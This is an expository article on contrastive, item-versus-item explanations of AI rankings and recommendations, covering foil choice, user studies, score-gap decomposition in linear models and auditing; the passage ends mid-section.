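# Contrastive, item-specific explanations of AI rankings and recommendations, and their use in auditing decisions

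## What it means to explain one ranked item against another

A ranking system orders items such as job applicants, loan applications, treatments, documents, or rival answers to the same question. An item-contrastive explanation gives the reasons item A ranks above item B. These explanations matter most when places are scarce. For example, a hiring manager may have a scoring model's ranked list of ten candidates but time to interview only five. She may not care much why the first candidate came first, but she has good reason to ask why the fifth ranks above the sixth, because the cutoff falls between them.

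Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2023) worked through this example with real records in *Evaluative Item-Contrastive Explanations in Rankings*. Their data covered 215 students at an Indian university, 148 of whom had found a job. They trained a logistic regression on 65% of the records to estimate each student's probability of finding a job. This type of model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. They then scored the remaining students and ranked them by score. Candidate 00079 came fifth with a score of 0.994, and candidate 00188 came sixth with 0.987. The fifth had much higher marks at the end of school (90.9% against 65.5%) and somewhat higher marks in tenth grade (84% against 78.5%). The sixth had work experience, which the fifth lacked, and slightly better degree marks (67% against 64.5%).

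In most rankings of this kind, each item has features, the model turns the features into a score, the scores determine the order, and a cutoff (here, five) separates the items that someone will select from the rest. The order of any two candidates depends on the difference between their scores, called the score gap. In a model that adds up weighted features, the gap is the sum of one contribution per feature. This model estimated whether a student would find any job, but the manager wants to know who suits hers. She cannot learn from any explanation of the score gap whether the model's estimate is a fair stand-in for suitability.

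A recommendation involves the same sorting, but the user sees only the top of the list, such as five suggested films. Castelnovo and colleagues limit their claims to rankings in which the user can see every item and its rank. The manager can ask about the sixth candidate because she can see that candidate on her screen. Someone choosing a film does not know what came sixth, so the system would have to supply the comparison item, the item B against which it explains item A. Researchers on recommender systems have nonetheless studied comparative explanations. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Comparative Explanations of Recommendations* that recommending is fundamentally about comparison, and that a good explanation should show why the system rates one item above another. Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026), in *Why This, Not That?*, still present "Why is item A ranked higher than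 item B?" as a new task, because most earlier work had explained items one at a time.

### Facts and foils

The usual account of questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?" comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). P is the fact, the thing that happened, and Q is the foil, the alternative that the questioner has in mind. Lipton held that to explain an event is to give its causes, but any event has a great many causes, and most are useless as answers. Specifying a foil narrows the field. Lipton's Difference Condition requires the answer to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen.

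Changing the foil can change the right answer, even though the fact and all its causes stay the same. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a high-altitude race that Johnson wins. If Johnson runs unusually well in thin air and Christie does not, the altitude explains why Johnson won rather than Christie, but it does not explain why Johnson won rather than Williams if Williams is also a high-altitude specialist.

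The same thing happens among the students. The fifth candidate's 84 per cent in tenth grade is an advantage against the sixth candidate but a disadvantage against the ninth, who scored 86.5. Work experience favours the sixth candidate over the fifth, but it makes no difference between the fifth and the ninth, because neither had any. The model also gave weight to taking science at school, but the fifth and sixth candidates both took it, so learning that the fifth did doesn't help the manager compare them.

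This gives a rough test for telling a reason specific to two items from a generic one, which is whether the sentence remains true when two other names are put into it. "The candidate's profile is a better match for the role" will remain true for almost any names, so it explains nothing about this pair. "The candidate's final school marks were 25 points higher" will remain true for very few. Specificity alone is not enough, because the two students presumably also differ in height, which had no part in the score.

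Real cases usually differ in several respects, and Lipton did not settle what an explanation requires when those differences pull in opposite directions, as they ordinarily do in a ranking. In the example, two features favour the fifth candidate and two favour the sixth. There is no agreed way to weigh such differences in explaining a famine or a horse race. A ranking is easier to explain in this respect than most of the events philosophers have written about, because the scoring model's weights show how much each difference contributed. The final school marks contributed most to the fifth candidate's lead, and the tenth-grade marks contributed about half as much.

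*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four findings about what people want from an explanation. People ask for explanations with a foil in mind, whether or not they mention it. They expect one or two causes and would find a complete list useless. They find a cause more useful than a probability or a statistical regularity. They also treat explaining as part of a conversation, so a good answer depends on what the listener already believes.

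Psychologists have found that people select causes mainly by looking at what differs between the fact and the foil, but also favour causes that seem abnormal. Asked why the Challenger shuttle exploded, people cite the faulty seals and not the oxygen in the atmosphere, which is present at every launch. They also prefer deliberate acts to accidents as causes. These habits work well enough in daily life but can mislead someone reading a ranking, because the feature that seems most remarkable may not be the one that contributed most to the score gap. A manager might focus on the fifth candidate's lack of work experience because it is striking, and it did count against that candidate, but another feature may have contributed more to the gap.

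Miller also points out that two complete explanations, one for each item, do not make a contrastive explanation. The reader would still have to find the differences.

### Four questions that sound alike

Miller takes three forms of contrastive question from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, and Castelnovo and colleagues add a fourth for rankings. In the hiring case, the four questions are as follows.

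- Why does candidate A count as suitable rather than unsuitable? (P-contrast: one item, two properties.)
- Why does A get an interview while B gets a rejection? (O-contrast: two items, two properties.)
- Why did A stand third last week, and why does A stand fifth now? (T-contrast: one item, two times.)
- Why does A stand above B? (Item-contrast.)

These questions need different answers. Whether a candidate is suitable depends on that candidate and a threshold, and both candidates may well meet it. The interview question also depends on the cutoff, so part of the answer is that the manager has only five places. With six, both candidates would get interviews without either having changed. Lipton noticed something similar when he asked why Jane rather than Frank won a prize and allowed that the committee sometimes awards two. A may have fallen from third to fifth only because two stronger people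 applied in the meantime.

Only the question of why A ranks above B isolates the two items. Castelnovo and colleagues point out that an item's position in a list depends on every item's score. If the system scores each item separately, the order of two items depends only on their own scores. A stronger late applicant would move the fifth and sixth candidates down to sixth and seventh, but the explanation of their order would not change. The foil is also unambiguous, because a strict ranking has no ties and the only alternative to A above B is B above A.

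A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. Writers on explainable AI often conflate it with a contrastive explanation, and the two are similar in that both involve something that did not happen. But a contrastive explanation describes two candidates as they are, as in "The fifth candidate had much better final school marks." A counterfactual explanation would name a mark at which the fifth candidate would have fallen behind the sixth, which describes a hypothetical student. According to Castelnovo and colleagues, a contrastive explanation accounts for the gap between fact and foil without offering a way to get from one to the other. The manager needs this kind of explanation because she is comparing two applications she cannot change, whereas an applicant who wants to do better next year needs a counterfactual one.

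These forms of explanation can be combined. In *Comparative Explanations via Counterfactual Reasoning in Recommendations*, Yu (2025) explains arbitrary pairs of recommended items using invented data produced by a "soft swap" operation. Yu compares items directly on the grounds that the leading counterfactual methods, which look for the smallest change to a product that would reverse its recommendation, often produce explanations with factual errors.

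### Reasons on both sides

Suppose the system answers the manager by listing only the fifth candidate's better marks. People already show position bias: they tend to look first at items higher in a list and choose them more often, even when the system behind the list is unreliable. Castelnovo and colleagues worry that a one-sided explanation, which gives only the reasons for the higher item, adds to the advantage that item already has from its position. They therefore propose an evaluative explanation, which also names the features in which the lower item did better. In the example, the manager would read that the fifth candidate had higher marks in both sets of school examinations and that the sixth had higher degree marks and previous work experience.

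The idea comes from a broader proposal by Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*. He imagines two friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always announces the right decision, confident or not, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller argues that most decision software works like Bluster. When he asked an audience at a talk which friend they preferred, only three people out of more than a hundred chose Bluster, though this is not evidence about who decides better.

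Evaluative AI, as he calls it, would behave like Prudence. It need not recommend anything, though it may narrow a long list of options to the plausible ones. The person then picks an option to examine and sees the evidence for and against it. His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool highlights three of seven possible diagnoses without indicating which is most likely. If the doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma, she sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, location on the back and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

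Miller groups ordinary contrastive explanation with Bluster because it only compares the recommended option with the others. It gives the strengths of the system's choice and the weaknesses of the alternatives, but it would not help a doctor compare the second and third options with each other.

Miller wants to address two opposite failures in how people have used decision software. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. In several experiments he cites, explanations meant to correct both failures had little effect, and in some they increased over-reliance, apparently because people did not pay attention to them. He suspects that a recommendation makes people fix on one answer and look only for evidence that supports it. He also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who jumped to a conclusion and then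 looked for evidence against it did best. Those who fixed on an initial diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence on several options takes more effort than accepting one. He recommends his approach for infrequent, fairly important decisions for which a person will be held accountable. Experiments are needed to test whether it improves those decisions.

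The version for rankings adopts only half of it. Castelnovo and colleagues give evidence on both sides but still show the ranked list, which is itself a recommendation. They argue that the manager can still reorder the list and that the explanation gives her grounds for doing so. For example, she may accept that school marks put the fifth candidate above the sixth, but prefer the sixth because she knows the job requires work experience. This is better than a list with no explanation, but it relies on her to resist the influence of the order, which is the source of the bias.

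### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

So far, the reasons given in the example have been the actual ones, because anybody can read them off the weights. With a more complicated system, the stated reasons may not be the actual ones. An explanation is faithful if its stated reasons are the ones that determined the system's output.

A factually correct explanation is easy to mistake for a faithful one. A different model might in practice rank applicants by postcode, while a program writes the explanations by looking for respectable differences between them. If candidate A lives in the favoured district and also has better marks than B, the program cites the marks. Every fact in the explanation is correct and specific to the pair, and the manager finds it sensible, but the marks had nothing to do with why the model ranked A above B.

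Researchers do not always aim for faithfulness. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support and Recommender Systems*, reviewed 217 studies and noted that there is no clear consensus on what makes an explanation good. Some explanations help people make better decisions, and others persuade them towards a particular choice. Yang and colleagues hold that users who read the explanations should ideally arrive at the same ranking as the system. An explanation could meet that standard while citing reasons that played no part in the ranking, and if the ranking were bad, meeting the standard would do harm. In his earlier review, Miller allows that when the purpose is to win trust, a less likely explanation might work better than a more likely one if people find it more convincing.

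Readers also can't be relied on to notice when an explanation is unfaithful to the system. In one of the experiments in that review, people judged "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" a likelier explanation of his trip to a restaurant than "Fred was hungry", although two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone. Miller's later paper cites a study in which participants gained confidence from explanations that contained no useful information. If empty explanations can reassure people, then reassurance is not evidence of faithfulness, which can be established only by comparing the stated reasons with how the system works. Varasteh and colleagues draw the same conclusion for recommenders. They argue that recent explanation methods have drifted away from the logic of the algorithms, and that properly explaining why A ranks above B requires going back to that logic.

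The distinction matters most to an auditor. An audit is a later check, by someone other than the decision maker, of both how a decision came about and, separately, whether it was justified. Miller's review distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone arrived at it. Suppose the sixth candidate complains and the auditor receives a persuasive justification in place of a faithful explanation. She will examine the school marks, find nothing wrong with them and close the file, and the postcode will never come up. With a faithful explanation of the original ranking, she could at least ask whether a mark from tenth grade should affect who gets an interview.

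## Choosing which item to compare with

An explanation of why one item ranks above another holds only for those two items, so somebody has to pick the comparison item before the explaining can start. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, call an explanation of one document's score pointwise and an explanation of why one document ranks above another pairwise. (A listwise explanation covers the top of a list as a whole.)

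In the student ranking, the fifth candidate's tenth-grade marks switched between counting for and against the candidate when the comparison item changed. The whole explanation can change too. In an invented example, a scoring model gives job applicants points for a written test, work experience and references, and the employer has five places. Anna comes fifth, Ben sixth and Chloe seventh.

| Points for | Anna (5th) | Ben (6th) | Chloe (7th) |
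|---|---|---|---|
| Written test | 30 | 20 | 32 |
| Work experience | 10 | 17 | 10 |
| References | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 55 | 52 | 48 |

Anna ranks above Ben because her ten-point lead on the test outweighs his seven-point lead in work experience. Their references make no difference. She ranks above Chloe because her references are worth nine points more. In this comparison, the test counts slightly against Anna, and work experience makes no difference.

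Both explanations are faithful, since every reason in them comes from the model's points. But someone who reads only the comparison with Ben will conclude that Anna got her place because of her test result, while someone who reads only the comparison with Chloe will conclude that Anna got it despite that result. A pointwise explanation would avoid having to choose a comparison, but it would list the test first, as Anna's largest source of points, which would puzzle Chloe, who did better in it.

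### When nobody names the comparison

An unstated foil is easy to mistake. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) opens with this story and then tests how people infer an unstated foil.

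In one study, 200 people read fifteen short scenes. In one scene, Frank would like cooler air, and Sally opens a window although the air conditioning would work better. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three foils, or alternatives to what she did, the questioner had in mind. Three other groups judged the alternatives without seeing the question. The first said what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. The second said which alternative was closest to what she did, and the third said what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead predicted the choice of foil best. Alone they accounted for 67% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 37% for closeness and 33% for expectations formed beforehand.

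This counts against the common software shortcut of comparing the winner with the runner-up. It also suggests that seeing a ranking changes what the reader wants to know. For example, a manager may have had no opinion of Ben until she saw him ranked one place below the cutoff.

Language models are worse than people at guessing foils. Besch and Gerstenberg tested four models on the same scenes. Llama-3.1-70B picked the most popular human answer in 12 of the 15 scenes and GPT-5.2 in 10, while two much smaller models picked it in 6 and 5. The models' choices of foil also did not follow consistently from their own judgements of what could have happened instead. Newer models may do better, but these models chose from only three given options, whereas a question about one applicant out of fifty has 49 possible comparison items. The researchers suggest that people who ask a chatbot a why-question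 may need to state the foil.

Another solution is to cover every foil at once, as Winikoff (2026) does in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* for software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals. If the user names no foil, the method keeps any reason that bears on at least one feasible alternative. If the user names one, it keeps only the reasons that bear on that foil. In the paper's example, an agent picks up its own staff card on the way to get coffee from the office kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out. The explanation of why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's has only two parts, that it had a card and that it preferred using its own.

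Covering every foil is safe, but it loses most of the usefulness of a contrastive explanation. In Anna's case, just two comparisons would bring all three features back into the explanation, and the test would appear as a reason both for and against her rank.

An explanation that names its foil can also fail if the reader had a different foil in mind. Winikoff showed people full and contrastive explanations in six scenarios and analysed 104 responses. People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios, the full one in two, and neither clearly in the other two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, a robot turned a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake, and so left out the fact that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff suspects that participants had never considered tossing it. The study did not test that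 guess, but it fits what Besch and Gerstenberg found.

### What each reader can use

Research on explanations has mostly addressed one kind of reader. Nunes and Jannach's review included only studies of explanations for end users, who are usually the people responsible for the decision. This excludes rejected applicants and auditors who examine the decision later. To choose a comparison for each of them, it helps to ask what they can do with the explanation.

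A manager with five places can swap one applicant for another, so by default she should see an applicant compared with the one just across the cutoff. Replacing Anna with Ben lowers the total score by only three points on the model's scale, so a modest disagreement with the model would justify the swap. Applicants with similar scores can still be quite different. Anna and Ben differ a good deal in both test results and experience, but these differences nearly cancel out in the score. If the manager thinks the model gives experience too little weight, she can use this comparison to see where that could change her choice.

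The default fails when she already has somebody else in mind. If Chloe impressed her at a careers fair, an explanation that compares Anna with Ben does not answer her question. The best comparison item for her is the one she would have picked herself. A system can ask her to choose before it shows its ranking, let her click on a name afterwards, or predict her choice from what other people chose in similar cases. Asking first gives the exact foil but takes time, and earlier experiments found that people tend to dislike getting advice after they have made up their minds. A prediction requires no effort from her but may be wrong.

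A rejected applicant wants to know what kept her out, so the useful comparison is with the lowest-ranked applicant who got in. For Chloe that is Anna, and the comparison shows that Chloe's references kept her out. A comparison with the top-ranked applicant would be just as accurate, but it would probably add shortcomings that were not the reason for her rejection. Comparing Chloe with Anna reveals something about Anna, so the employer may prefer to use a typical successful applicant, built from averages.

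Comparing with a typical item can also mislead. If half the successful applicants have ten years' experience and half have none, the average is five years, which none of them has. And because the typical successful applicant scores well above the cutoff, the comparison exaggerates how far Chloe fell short. A typical item is more useful to a reader who has no particular rival in mind and wants to know how one applicant differs from the others.

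An auditor needs to choose her own pairs. If she suspects that postcodes affect the ranking, she will look for two applicants who differ mainly in where they live. She should also compare applicants on either side of the cutoff, where the ranking decided who got an interview. Comparing a random pair explains little to a manager, who has no reason to care why the 12th applicant ranked above the 40th. Random pairs are more useful to an auditor because nobody chose them to make the system look good, and a large enough number of them will show which features usually affect the ranking.

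### Predicting the choice a person would have made

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that predicts the foil. They wanted explanations to address the mistake a person was likely to make, and they doubted that the model's second choice would reveal it. In their task, people chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, such as Natalie, who is 62, retired and not very active. She wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, and she enjoys indoor group activities.

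The system has four modules. The task model supplies the AI's choice by scoring each exercise with the formula

f = w · g(x, y)

where x describes the person, y describes the exercise, g measures how well the two match on intensity, goals and preferences, and w holds the weight of each kind of match. To find the weights, the researchers took 322 comparisons between pairs of exercises from an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, and trained a simple classifier to predict which exercise of a pair the expert would prefer. For Natalie the AI's choice was pilates.

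The second module, a model of people, uses the same formula with different weights, learned from 100 choices that 20 crowdworkers made without help. For Natalie, it predicted resistance training. Its predictions were only moderately accurate, with 69% of pairwise preferences correct, partly because people's choices varied so much. On 50 test characters, it gave the same answer as the expert's weights 60% of the time. A comparison needs two different items, so when the answers matched, the system used the exercise that the model of people ranked second, but still introduced it on screen as the choice of "many people".

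The contrast module then finds the dimensions on which the two exercises differ. For each dimension, it multiplies each match by the expert's weight and subtracts the foil's result from that of the AI's choice. A positive difference favours the AI's choice, and a negative one favours the foil. The module drops any dimension where the difference is zero.

Finally, the language model GPT-4 turns this into prose. It receives Natalie's description, the two exercises and the dimensions on which each is better, and it adds everyday facts that connect them, such as that cardio helps with weight loss. Other modules have already chosen the reasons, so GPT-4 has little opportunity to invent any. One of the researchers read every explanation and found only occasional confusion between indoor and outdoor preferences. In Natalie's explanation, GPT-4 first wrote that resistance training might build muscle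 better, then that pilates does more for flexibility. The template gives the foil's advantages one opening sentence and uses the bullet points for those of the AI's choice, so it favours that choice more than an evaluative explanation would.

### What the experiment found

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 American adults online and analysed the results of 628, after excluding those who answered implausibly fast, paused for too long or seemed not to have understood the task. Each participant did five tasks alone, then 14 under one of five conditions, then five more alone. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's choice with a one-sided explanation. Two groups saw contrastive explanations before deciding, one with a predicted foil and the other with a random foil. The last group chose first and then saw why the AI's choice was better than theirs. The researchers simulated the AI and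 set it to be right in ten of the 14 tasks.

Learning means the share of correct answers in the final five tasks. All percentages below are adjusted for how well people did in the first five.

| Condition | Learning | Accuracy with help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | 31% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 54% | 54% |
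| Contrastive, user-entered foil | 43% | 57% | 59% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 56% | 58% |

People who saw a predicted foil learned more than those who saw one-sided explanations, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). Compared with having no AI, the effect size was 0.65 for a predicted foil, 0.47 for a user-entered one and 0.40 for a random one, all statistically significant. One-sided explanations had an effect size of 0.30, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

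The comparison between predicted and random foils is the most relevant to choosing a foil, but the evidence for a difference is weaker here. The effect was 0.26, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.50, and was only marginally significant after correction (p = 0.09). The researchers point out that even a random exercise from a list of seven was a fairly sensible suggestion. A random medical treatment would often be absurd, and a random applicant from a long list might be hopeless, so a good foil could matter more in those settings, though this has yet to be shown.

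Explanations with a user-entered foil did not teach people significantly more than one-sided explanations (d = 0.16), even though the foil was exactly the one the person had in mind. They also did not differ significantly from explanations with a predicted foil. This may be because participants who agreed with the AI had no foil to enter and saw a one-sided explanation instead.

Accuracy during the 14 tasks differed little between types of explanation. Compared with one-sided explanations, the effect was −0.15 for a predicted foil and −0.08 for a user-entered one, and neither difference was significant. But the interval for a predicted foil runs from −0.39 to 0.10, so the study does not rule out a modest loss. Over-reliance did not fall either. When the AI was wrong, people with its help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, against 29% for people working alone on the same tasks.

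Participants also rated their experience on five-point scales. Those who saw a predicted foil felt more competent than those who had to enter their own (about 3.7 against 3.3), freer in their choices (3.9 against 3.7) and closer to the AI in trust and reasoning (3.4 against 3.0). Compared with one-sided explanations, predicted foils improved only the sense of freedom, by about 0.2 points. Random foils did as well as predicted ones on all these measures, so people apparently liked having a comparison even if it wasn't a good one. Participants' sense of competence did not correlate with how much they had learned.

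The final tasks came straight after the others, so the study did not test whether the learning lasted. It used only one type of task, and its participants were crowdworkers rather than professionals. Buçinca and colleagues expect smaller gains in hiring, where there are fewer facts to learn than in exercise. The study gives a hiring manager some reason to prefer a comparison that anticipates her own choice, but it does not show that she would choose better applicants.

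In a separate check, the predicted foil matched the task model's second choice about 63% of the time. When there is only one place to fill, the second choice is the item just below the cutoff. A system with no data on people's choices could therefore start with that item and would often, though far from always, make the same comparison.

### Picking the comparison and picking the impression

Suppose Chloe asks why she did not get an interview, and the employer replies that Anna beat Ben to the last interview place because of the written test. This is true, but Chloe did better on the test than either of them, and she does not learn that her references kept her out. An employer that does not want to discuss how it scores references can use this comparison to avoid the subject without saying anything false. It can also make Anna look outstanding by comparing her with someone weak in everything.

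A similar problem arose in the exercise experiment. When the simulated AI was wrong, the system suggested the wrong answer that people were most likely to choose and compared it with an even worse one. It justified the suggestion using the expert's weights, although those weights had not produced it. Participants therefore read plausible reasons for a bad choice, and more than half of them followed the suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people took the better of the two options they were shown. It remains to be tested whether a better foil would have led them away from the AI's mistake.

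Using an item as the comparison also makes people more likely to choose it. When the AI was right, people in the predicted-foil group chose the foil 14% of the time, against 5% in the one-sided group, where the screen did not mention it. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 17% and 8%. People chose random foils at similar rates, which suggests that they were responding to the mention of an item more than to its merits. If the same holds in hiring, a system that always compares Anna with Ben will help Ben at Chloe's expense, even though it ranks him below Anna every time.

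The obvious remedy is to let the reader change the comparison. Winikoff recommends that users name the foil themselves, and Nunes and Jannach see explanations as a possible starting point for giving users more control over a system. A hiring tool could simply show a menu of applicants beside the explanation. A manager who switched from Ben to Chloe would see the test change from a reason for Anna's rank into a reason against it, and would learn that neither comparison fully explains the rank.

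A menu does not help people who cannot see the list, such as Chloe, who does not know who else applied. Even a manager who can see everyone may not change the default, so the default still matters. It is safest to choose the default by a rule set before anyone sees the ranking, such as "the first applicant below the cutoff", and to state the rule next to the explanation.

A manager who can choose the comparison can also pick one that flatters her favourite. If she prefers Anna because of her references, she can compare Anna only with Chloe and never look at Ben. An auditor who sees only the comparisons that the manager or the employer selected learns how they would like the decision to look, so she should choose some pairs herself.

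## Building the explanation from a scoring model with known weights

Once someone has picked the two items to compare, most of the explanation is arithmetic if the scoring model's weights are known. This idea predates the current interest in explaining AI. In *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, Klein (1987) proposed a general program called UTIL to explain the choices of additive value models, which score options by adding up weighted ratings.

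For rankings, Castelnovo and colleagues set out four steps: find the differences between the two items, assign each difference to the item it favours, order the differences by importance, and select the ones to show. Anyone who has the weights will get the same results from the first three steps. Selecting which differences to show, and wording them, requires judging how much the reader can take in.

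### Splitting the score gap

If the model has p features, the gap between item A and item B is

score gap = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₚ(aₚ − bₚ)

Here w₁ is the weight of the first feature, and a₁ and b₁ are its values for A and B. Each product is one feature's contribution to the gap. If the total is positive, A ranks above B.

The subtraction removes everything the two items share, including any constant the model adds to every score. A feature affects the comparison only if it has a nonzero weight and the two items differ on it, which is why science at school contributes nothing to the comparison of the fifth and sixth students.

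Ouerdane (2026), in *Shedding Light on Explainability of Decisions Stemming from Additive Decision Models*, gives another reason to work with differences. The ratings in an additive model have an arbitrary zero and unit, so "0.7 on price" means nothing by itself, but people can easily compare two prices. Castelnovo and colleagues put all the marks on a common scale before training their model, which makes the weights easier to compare. This choice of unit does not affect the contributions, because going back to ordinary marks would multiply each difference by some factor and divide its weight by the same factor, leaving their product the same.

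These contributions are exact because they are the quantities the model added up. Estimated contributions can be less accurate. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME, two common methods for estimating contributions from outside a model, to a transparent model with known feature importances. On a scale where 1 means the estimated order of importance matches the known order, one version of SHAP reached 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples. These figures measure importance across a whole dataset, not between two items, but known weights have the same advantage in both cases.

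### Probabilities and log-odds

The scores in the student ranking are probabilities of finding a job. The fifth and sixth candidates' scores look almost equal. The contributions do not add up to the difference between these scores because the weighted sum in a logistic regression gives the log-odds, not the probability. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of finding a job divided by the probability of not finding one.

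| | 00079 (5th) | 00188 (6th) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.99418 | 0.9872 |
| Odds | 171 to 1 | 77 to 1 |
| Log-odds | 5.14 | 4.35 |

Before rounding, the fifth candidate's log-odds are 0.795, or about 0.80, higher than the sixth's, so the fifth candidate's odds are 2.2 times as high. An explanation has to divide up this log-odds gap.

The effect of a log-odds gap on probability depends on how high the probabilities already are. The model rates both students as nearly certain to find a job, so the 0.80 gap between them amounts to only 0.7 of a percentage point. In the middle of the scale, the same gap would separate a candidate with a 50% chance from one with a 69% chance. The manager could therefore accept every reason for the order and still regard these two students as about equally likely to find a job.

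### Which differences favour which candidate

Castelnovo and colleagues published the students' marks but showed the weights only as bars in a chart, so the contributions below are illustrative. They add up to the actual gap and follow the pattern the paper describes.

| Feature | 00079 (5th) | 00188 (6th) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final school marks (upper secondary) | 90.9 | 65.5 | +1.30 |
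| Tenth-grade marks (lower secondary) | 84 | 78.5 | +0.60 |
| Work experience | No | Yes | −0.90 |
| Degree marks | 64.5 | 67 | −0.20 |
| Science at school | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Total | | | +0.80 |

A difference favours candidate 00079 if its contribution is positive and 00188 if it is negative. Castelnovo and colleagues order the reasons by the size of their contributions, ignoring sign, which puts final school marks first, then work experience, tenth-grade marks and degree marks.

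All the weights here are positive, so the candidate with the higher value always gains, but other models can have negative weights. In a second experiment, with about 10,000 records of credit card holders, the researchers ranked customers by how likely they were to close their accounts, so that a bank employee could contact those most at risk. The number of bank products a customer held had a negative weight. The customer in sixth place held six products and the one in 19th place held two, so this difference favoured the customer in 19th place. A program that compared only the values, without the sign of the weight, would have assigned the reason to the wrong customer.

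In the student table, the two reasons for 00079 total 1.90, but the reasons for 00188 cancel 1.10 of that, leaving a lead of 0.80. A manager who gets a one-sided explanation, covering only the school marks, will think the lead is more than twice as large as it is.

Percentages make this harder to see. In their chart for this pair, Castelnovo and colleagues express each contribution as a percentage of the gap. On the illustrative figures, final school marks account for 163% of the gap, tenth-grade marks for 75%, work experience for −113% and degree marks for −25%. These add up to 100%, but few managers will know how to interpret a reason that accounts for 163% of the gap. The percentages also grow as the gap shrinks, so they are largest where the order matters least. Dividing each contribution by the total size of all the contributions (3.00) gives more manageable figures (43%, 20%, 30% and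 7%), but these no longer show whom each reason favours or how big the lead is.

The published list is enough to work out the real contributions. Each of the ten students gives one equation linking features to log-odds, and there are only six unknowns: four weights and two constants, one for science students and one for commerce students. The contributions are about +2.0 for final school marks, +0.8 for tenth-grade marks, −1.7 for work experience and −0.3 for degree marks. Their order is the same as in the illustrative figures, but the positive and negative contributions are both larger, so a one-sided explanation would exaggerate the lead even more.

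The same calculation would work for any linear model if a list shows enough items with their features and exact scores. An employer that publishes such a list has in effect published its weights. An auditor can use the calculation to check whether the employer's stated weights produced the list.

### Selecting the reasons to show

Castelnovo and colleagues had only four reasons to show, so they showed them all. For models with more features, such as 30, they suggest selecting a fixed number of top reasons for each item, or adding reasons from largest to smallest until they cover a set share of the total. They also suggest a mixed rule that applies the share first and then adds reasons if either item has too few.

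Applied to the illustrative contributions, different rules give the manager quite different impressions of the same pair.

| Rule | Reasons for 00079 | Reasons for 00188 | Sum of the reasons shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reasons for the higher item | Final school marks, tenth-grade marks | None | +1.90 |
| Two largest overall | Final school marks | Work experience | +0.40 |
| Largest until they cover 80% of total size | Final school marks, tenth-grade marks | Work experience | +1.00 |
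| At least two for each item | Final school marks, tenth-grade marks | Work experience, degree marks | +0.80 |

The two largest reasons here favour different candidates, but the rule does not guarantee this. When 00188 is compared with the first-place student, 00034, both reasons favour 00034, who had much better degree marks (81 against 67) and better tenth-grade marks (87 against 78.5).

Using a share of the total has the same weakness, and the result depends on where the designer sets the threshold. At 70%, the manager would see two reasons. Raising the threshold to 80% adds tenth-grade marks and increases the fifth candidate's apparent lead from 0.40 to 1.00. The share also has to be measured against the total size rather than the gap. If it were measured against the gap, the final school marks alone would meet any threshold up to 100%, and the rule would stop there and leave out work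 experience.

Requiring a minimum number of reasons for each item prevents one-sided explanations but can promote trivial reasons. Candidate 00188 did better than 00034 only in final school marks, by 65.5 to 65. Under a rule that requires one reason for each candidate, the manager would still read that 00188 had higher final school marks. A sensible exception would be to drop any reason below a certain size and state that the lower-ranked candidate has no substantial advantage.

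In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) explain why a program that learns from rewards prefers one action to another by splitting its expected reward into types, such as gold gained or fuel spent. Their rule finds the smallest set of reasons for the preferred action that together outweigh all the reasons against it. It then adds just enough of the reasons against to show why none of the chosen reasons can be left out.

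For the students, the reasons favoring 00188 add up to 1.10, less than the 1.30 that the final school marks alone contribute to the other side, so one reason is enough. The rule then adds work experience, the largest consideration in 00188's favor. The resulting explanation is short and proves the order, so the manager can be sure that nothing left out would reverse it.

The rule is also sensitive to small changes. If the contributions are calculated from the published list, final school marks contribute about one hundredth less than the reasons for 00188. The rule would then have to add tenth-grade marks, and showing that both sets of marks are necessary would require including both reasons for 00188. The explanation would grow from two reasons to four because of a difference too small to matter.

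### Setting reasons against each other

A list of reasons for each side leaves the reader to work out how they balance. Ouerdane gives an example of two candidates, x and y, graded in seven medical subjects.

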